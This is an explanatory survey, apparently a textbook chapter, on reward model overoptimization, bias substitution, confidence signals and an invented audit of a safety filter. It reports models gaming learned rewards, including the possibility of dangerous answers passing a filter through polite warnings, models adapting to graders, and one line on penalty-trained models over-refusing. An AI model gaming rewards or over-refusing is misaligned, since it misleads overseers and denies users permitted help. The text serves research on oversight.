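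Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied the same idea to a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They used an SAE to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how strongly the probe weighted them and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both changed 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent.

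Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their effect on the answer, so their large effect is unsurprising. The gap was smaller, at 12.2 against 8.5 percent, when they ranked features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The small effect of the probe's top features is more informative. In a test on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and the model became no more accurate. The shared features clearly influenced which word the model wrote, but this does not show that they represented truth.

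### Do language models act on their confidence?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* combines measurement with intervention. The researchers first gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, corrected with a fitted temperature. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. For GPT-4o, a 0.1 increase in first-round confidence lowered the chance of abstaining in the second round by about 12 percentage points. Confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did.

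A correlation like this could have another cause, so the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, then subtracted the average over 25 questions where it only barely favoured one. They added this vector to the activations or subtracted it while the model responded to 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2 percent of these without intervention. The strongest subtraction raised the rate to 66.5 percent, and the strongest addition lowered it to 7.0 percent. General disruption is unlikely to explain these changes, because adding and subtracting the vector had opposite effects.

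It is less certain that the vector represents confidence in being right. The researchers built it from the contrast between answering and abstaining, so it may partly represent a readiness to answer. They attribute 67.1 percent of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2 percent to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But the model always chose its most probable option, so the shift in probability is nearly the same as the decision it is meant to explain. The correlation with first-round confidence is better evidence that the vector represents confidence, because the researchers measured first-round confidence before the models could abstain.

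The signal was also a weak guide to correctness. With the strongest subtraction, Gemma answered 33.5 percent of the questions and got 59.2 percent of those right. With the strongest addition, it answered 93 percent and got 53.7 percent right. If the intervention did not change the answers, the model was right on about 51 percent of the additional questions, only 8 points below its accuracy under the strongest subtraction. A probe on its activations just before the answer also separated right from wrong answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59. An internal quantity can therefore control a model's behaviour without predicting correctness well enough for an overseer to rely on it.

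These results come from short factual questions that the models answered without reasoning first. Models that reason at length may use confidence differently, for example to decide when to check a step.

### An audit of a proposed safety filter

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A company has trained a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where annotators had marked the safer response in each pair. The model gives the safer response the higher score in 92 percent of new pairs. An engineer proposes using it to block every chatbot response that scores below 0.

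The team writes down its interpretation, that responses scoring below 0 are probably unsafe, and requires the filter to stop at least 95 percent of unsafe responses and block at most 5 percent of safe ones. The team then notes that adding the same number to every score for a prompt would change neither the training loss nor the 92 percent accuracy, so neither is evidence for a cutoff of 0.

Next, the team retrains the reward model with five seeds. On the same 10,000 responses, the cutoff of 0 blocks 4, 7, 9, 15 or 22 percent, depending on the version. The team replaces it with a separate cutoff for each version, set to block 10 percent. Any two versions still agree on only about 700 of the 1,000 responses each blocks.

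The 10,000 responses are a random sample from ordinary use. Reviewers label the responses without seeing the scores and find 200 unsafe ones. The table shows the results for one version of the reward model at three cutoffs.

| Share of responses blocked | Unsafe responses blocked | Safe responses blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 of 200 (60%) | 880 of 9,800 (9%) |
| 20% | 150 of 200 (75%) | 1,850 of 9,800 (19%) |
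| 45% | 190 of 200 (95%) | 4,310 of 9,800 (44%) |

No cutoff meets both targets, so the team rejects the filter. The 60 percent figure has a sampling error of about 7 points either way, which is too small to change the decision. The 92 percent accuracy was real, but it measured only comparisons within prompts.

The team runs two more tests to find out why the filter failed. For a null model, it replaces every response with the same neutral sentence, scores that sentence after each prompt, and blocks the responses to the lowest-scoring 10 percent of prompts. This version stops 105 of the 200 unsafe responses without access to any of them, whereas blocking at random would stop about 20. Most of the filter's success could therefore come from recognizing risky topics, which would also explain why it blocks so many harmless answers about them.

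Editors can test what the filter's score encodes by changing the responses and checking whether the score follows. Changing the score directly would only show that the filter uses it. The editors add one dangerous instruction to each of 100 safe responses that had passed, keeping the length and tone similar, and only 35 fall below the cutoff. They also add a polite warning to each of 100 unsafe responses that the filter had blocked, leaving the dangerous content in place, and 40 rise above the cutoff. The filter fails to block most of the responses with added dangerous instructions, and a polite warning can raise the score without making the response safer.

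The team instead uses the score to decide which responses to review first. Among the 1,000 lowest-scoring responses, 12 percent are unsafe, compared with 2 percent overall, so reviewers who start there will find problems faster. They also need to check a random sample of the remaining responses, because 80 of those are unsafe. For the filter, the team plans to train a classifier on the reviewers' labels and test it on newly labeled responses. If the company later trains the chatbot to score highly on the same reward model, the team will have to repeat the audit, because the chatbot could learn to add polite warnings to dangerous answers.

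## What happens to a sound reading once the quantity is optimized

The tests in the previous section check how well a number tracks its target on a particular set of responses. If developers train a model to raise that number, the model writes different responses, and nobody has checked whether the number still tracks its target on those.

Suppose a reward model learns from answers of 50 to 300 words, and longer answers in that range are better because they contain more information. The reward model can predict quality well on similar answers by relying partly on length. A language model trained to raise the score may go on to write 600 words, then 1,000, although the extra words no longer help. The reward model is still as accurate on the original test answers. Researchers call it *overoptimization* when raising a learned score makes the real objective worse.

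### Reward model overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels, then optimized language models against the proxies while tracking the gold score. They optimized with PPO and with *best-of-n*, which samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

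They measured how far each method had moved from the original model by the *KL divergence*, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the new model's responses. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

PPO: R = d(a − b·log d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. The gold score first rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score, 1, at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. At d = 3, or about 22,000 samples, the gold score is down to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

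Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and the same variance. Responses with a proxy score of 4 then have an average quality of 2, and those with a score of 6 average 3. The score exaggerates the improvement, but quality still improves. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, though they did not test this explanation separately.

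Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Penalizing distance from the original model worked like stopping training early, because it did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also expected the curves to stop holding once models could deliberately manipulate a proxy. The models of 2022 were too weak for that, but experiments by Højmark and colleagues suggest that some newer models already adapt to what they believe a grader rewards.

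*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization. GPT-4's judgments served as the measure of quality. The PPO formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not relieve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

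Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over that 500-fold range of M, √(log M) rises by only about 40 percent. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

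Their theory explains the slow growth by treating the task as choosing the best of many random draws. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above it. They prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise this limit. The bound explains why gains level off but not why they turn into losses. Aouad and colleagues did not test it on human preferences or train a language model against the proxies.

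### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Developers who know that a reward model favours long answers can subtract a length penalty from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that this penalty can shift optimization pressure to another flaw that the reward model rewards. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an open Skywork reward model with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt instead of using a critic. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens and ran training four times for each value of λ.

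| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, free-form answers (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
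| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy and sycophancy (last row) held steady. But free-form accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, and stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty caused neither problem. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have approved the penalty.

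Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence. They reason that reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, and that a length penalty also discourages hedging. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence of harm. Average confidence rose by only 4 points, so most of the increase in calibration error came from the loss of accuracy. They did not directly test whether the trained model's reward depended more on confidence. The size of the harm is also uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for free-form accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and the experiment used one language model, one reward model and one training dataset.

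In an experiment by Miao and colleagues, models trained with a similar penalty became too cautious and refused too many requests. The researchers did not compare these refusals with those of a model trained without the penalty.

### Why audit data cannot separate a fix from a failure

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on *audit data*, a fixed set of prompts and responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this check can give identical results whether the correction worked, moved the bias elsewhere or overcorrected.

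The proof uses a simple example in which each response has three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone. The flawed reward model adds all three features, and the fix removes length from the sum. The features are uncorrelated in the audit data, but length may be correlated with the other two in responses from the language model that developers are about to train.

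If a starting model's features y are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation matrix Σ, then training it on the reward c·y, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, shifts the average features to Σc/β. The fix changes c from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1). The table uses β = 1 and compares training with and without the fix for four starting models.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in length | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
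|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful fix |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Relocated bias |
| 0 | +0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the starting model's longer responses tend to be better, so rewarding length also raised quality. Removing that reward makes the responses worse.

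The audit data, the reward model, the fix and the true reward are the same in all four rows. Any score computed from them must therefore be the same too, whether it measures ranking accuracy, correlation with length or agreement with the true reward. Even knowing the true quality of every audit response doesn't help, because the outcomes differ only in the starting model, which the audit data does not describe. (In the published proof, length and confidence have a positive correlation, so confidence falls where it rises here. The definition of a relocated bias counts a change in either direction, which is broader than the name suggests.)

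Audit data can still be useful despite the proof. If the audit responses come from the starting model and the developer knows β, weighting each response by exp(score/β) gives an estimate of what the trained model will write. This fails when training makes rare responses common, because a response with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in a sample of 10,000. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which reward models' benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n and 0.61 with the results of PPO. An audit score is therefore useful for predicting the results of training, but it isn't proof that a fix worked.

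### What evidence tells the outcomes apart

To tell the outcomes apart, a developer can optimize the same starting model twice, once against the original reward model and once against the corrected one. The developer then has to compare the outputs for true quality and for other unwanted features that optimization might now favor. The fix succeeded if quality rises and those features stay the same. If quality falls, the developer can check those features to see whether the bias has moved to one of them or the fix has removed something useful.

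Lamparth and colleagues also prove that this evidence is sufficient, but the proof follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. Obtaining the evidence is harder, because the developer needs a measure of quality that does not share the reward model's flaws and has to decide in advance which features to watch. Lamparth and colleagues recommend watching at least length, confidence and sycophancy. A clean result rules out a shift to the watched features but not to one that nobody measured.

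An overcorrection may only mean that the correction was too strong. The developer can test this by applying a quarter or half of it, and can use a weaker version if it gives better results than no correction. In the last row of the table, no weaker version would help, because quality falls in proportion to the strength of the correction.

Lamparth and colleagues advise testing at least two different starting models and reporting how the correction changes the spread of the scores. Halving every score has the same effect on training as doubling β, but it doesn't change ranking accuracy because the rankings stay the same.

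None of the 30 published works surveyed on correcting biases reported enough evidence to establish a successful fix. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 measured an improvement in the optimized outputs but did not report the other features that needed checking. The remaining 13 did not measure how quality changed after optimization.

### Editing a reward model's internal representations

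Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried to remove biases inside the reward model, without retraining it. To find a direction that represents length, they averaged the reward model's activations for long correct answers to mathematics problems, subtracted the average for short correct answers, and scaled the result to length 1. With this direction as p and the original activations as h, the edited activations are

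h − (p·h)p.

The edit removes the part of h that lies along p. For example, if h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), the edited activations are (0, 4).

Of the five open reward models tested, the one older model favoured long answers. Several of the four recent models favoured short ones, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, so overcorrection does occur in released models. Editing reduced the length bias in both directions.

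The edit also reduced a bias against uncertainty. Before it, all five models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Afterwards, they still scored direct answers higher on questions they could judge correctly, but scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. Position bias, which makes a score depend on where an answer appears in a list, fell significantly in three models.

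The right strength of an edit varied between models. In a related test, Fein and colleagues had reward models score three confidence labels (low, medium and high), then measured how well the top-scoring label correlated with whether the model had chosen the correct answer. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

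Editing could not reduce the reward models' sycophancy without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. On questions the reward models otherwise got right, they favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24 and 63 percent of the time. Fein and colleagues also classify sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models as too complex for this kind of edit. The correlation between these styles and the scores was weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

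The edits had little effect on general accuracy. Removing the directions for length, uncertainty and position together lowered the average on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. This is audit data, however, so it can't show what happens when a language model is optimized against the edited scores.

### Whether editing escapes the substitution problem

Both papers report a partial test with best-of-64. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and the original and edited versions of each reward model each picked one. The table shows how often the edited version's picks beat the original's in a length-adjusted comparison. The last column gives results for a rival method by Huang and colleagues, which fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score.

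| Reward model | Win rate after editing | Win rate after subtracting the curve |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Editing improved four models' picks but worsened the AllenAI model's. Average accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, but almost all of the gain came from the older model.

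An audit that pools all prompts can mislead. On pooled prompts, the rival method cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-64 compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Editing reduced the within-prompt correlation to about 0.04, so it did better on the comparisons that affect the result.

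These results do not show that editing avoids the substitution problem. The researchers did not measure whether the selected responses became more confident or more sycophantic. Choosing among 64 responses is also mild optimization, and the researchers did not train a language model against an edited reward model in either paper. Editing out length, uncertainty and position together would still let sycophancy affect the scores, so optimization could shift toward it. Fein and colleagues suggest that correcting one feature may redirect a bias instead of removing it.

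### Keeping some measurements out of training

People overseeing a model should judge it by a measure that it was not trained on, and they should test that measure again on the trained model's own outputs. In the length-penalty experiment, calibration error was not part of the reward, and it revealed a problem that the length figures did not. If developers had also trained the model to reduce calibration error, the model could have brought the error close to zero by stating 41 percent confidence in every answer, without correcting any of them.

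A second reward model is not enough to provide a separate check. If both reward models start from the same pretrained model, they may share errors, as *Helping or Herding?* found, so a response that exploits one may also score highly on the other. Human labels are a better check, but they take a lot of time to collect. Suppose about 80 percent of a model's answers are acceptable and an overseer wants to detect a fall of 2 percentage points. For that fall to be twice the standard error, people would have to label about 3,200 answers from each of two models. At five minutes per answer, this takes more than 500 hours, and the overseer has to repeat it after each major round of training.

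Developers can also retrain the reward model on new labels for the language model's current responses. From their PPO formula, Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting training into k such rounds raises the final gold score by b·d·log k. Four rounds would add about 1.4·b·d and sixteen about 2.8·b·d, so each further gain of the same size requires four times as many rounds. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. The overseer needs a separate set of labels for an independent check, because labels used for retraining can't provide one.

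Keeping a measure out of training means giving up a useful training signal. A team that finds its model is overconfident will want to penalize overconfidence in training, and will then need another way to check for it.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several finished models also optimizes the score. Suppose a team trains 20 equally good models and releases the one with the highest safety score. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner's score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Retesting the chosen model on new prompts removes this upward bias, but the team has to pay for a second set of labels not used in the choice.
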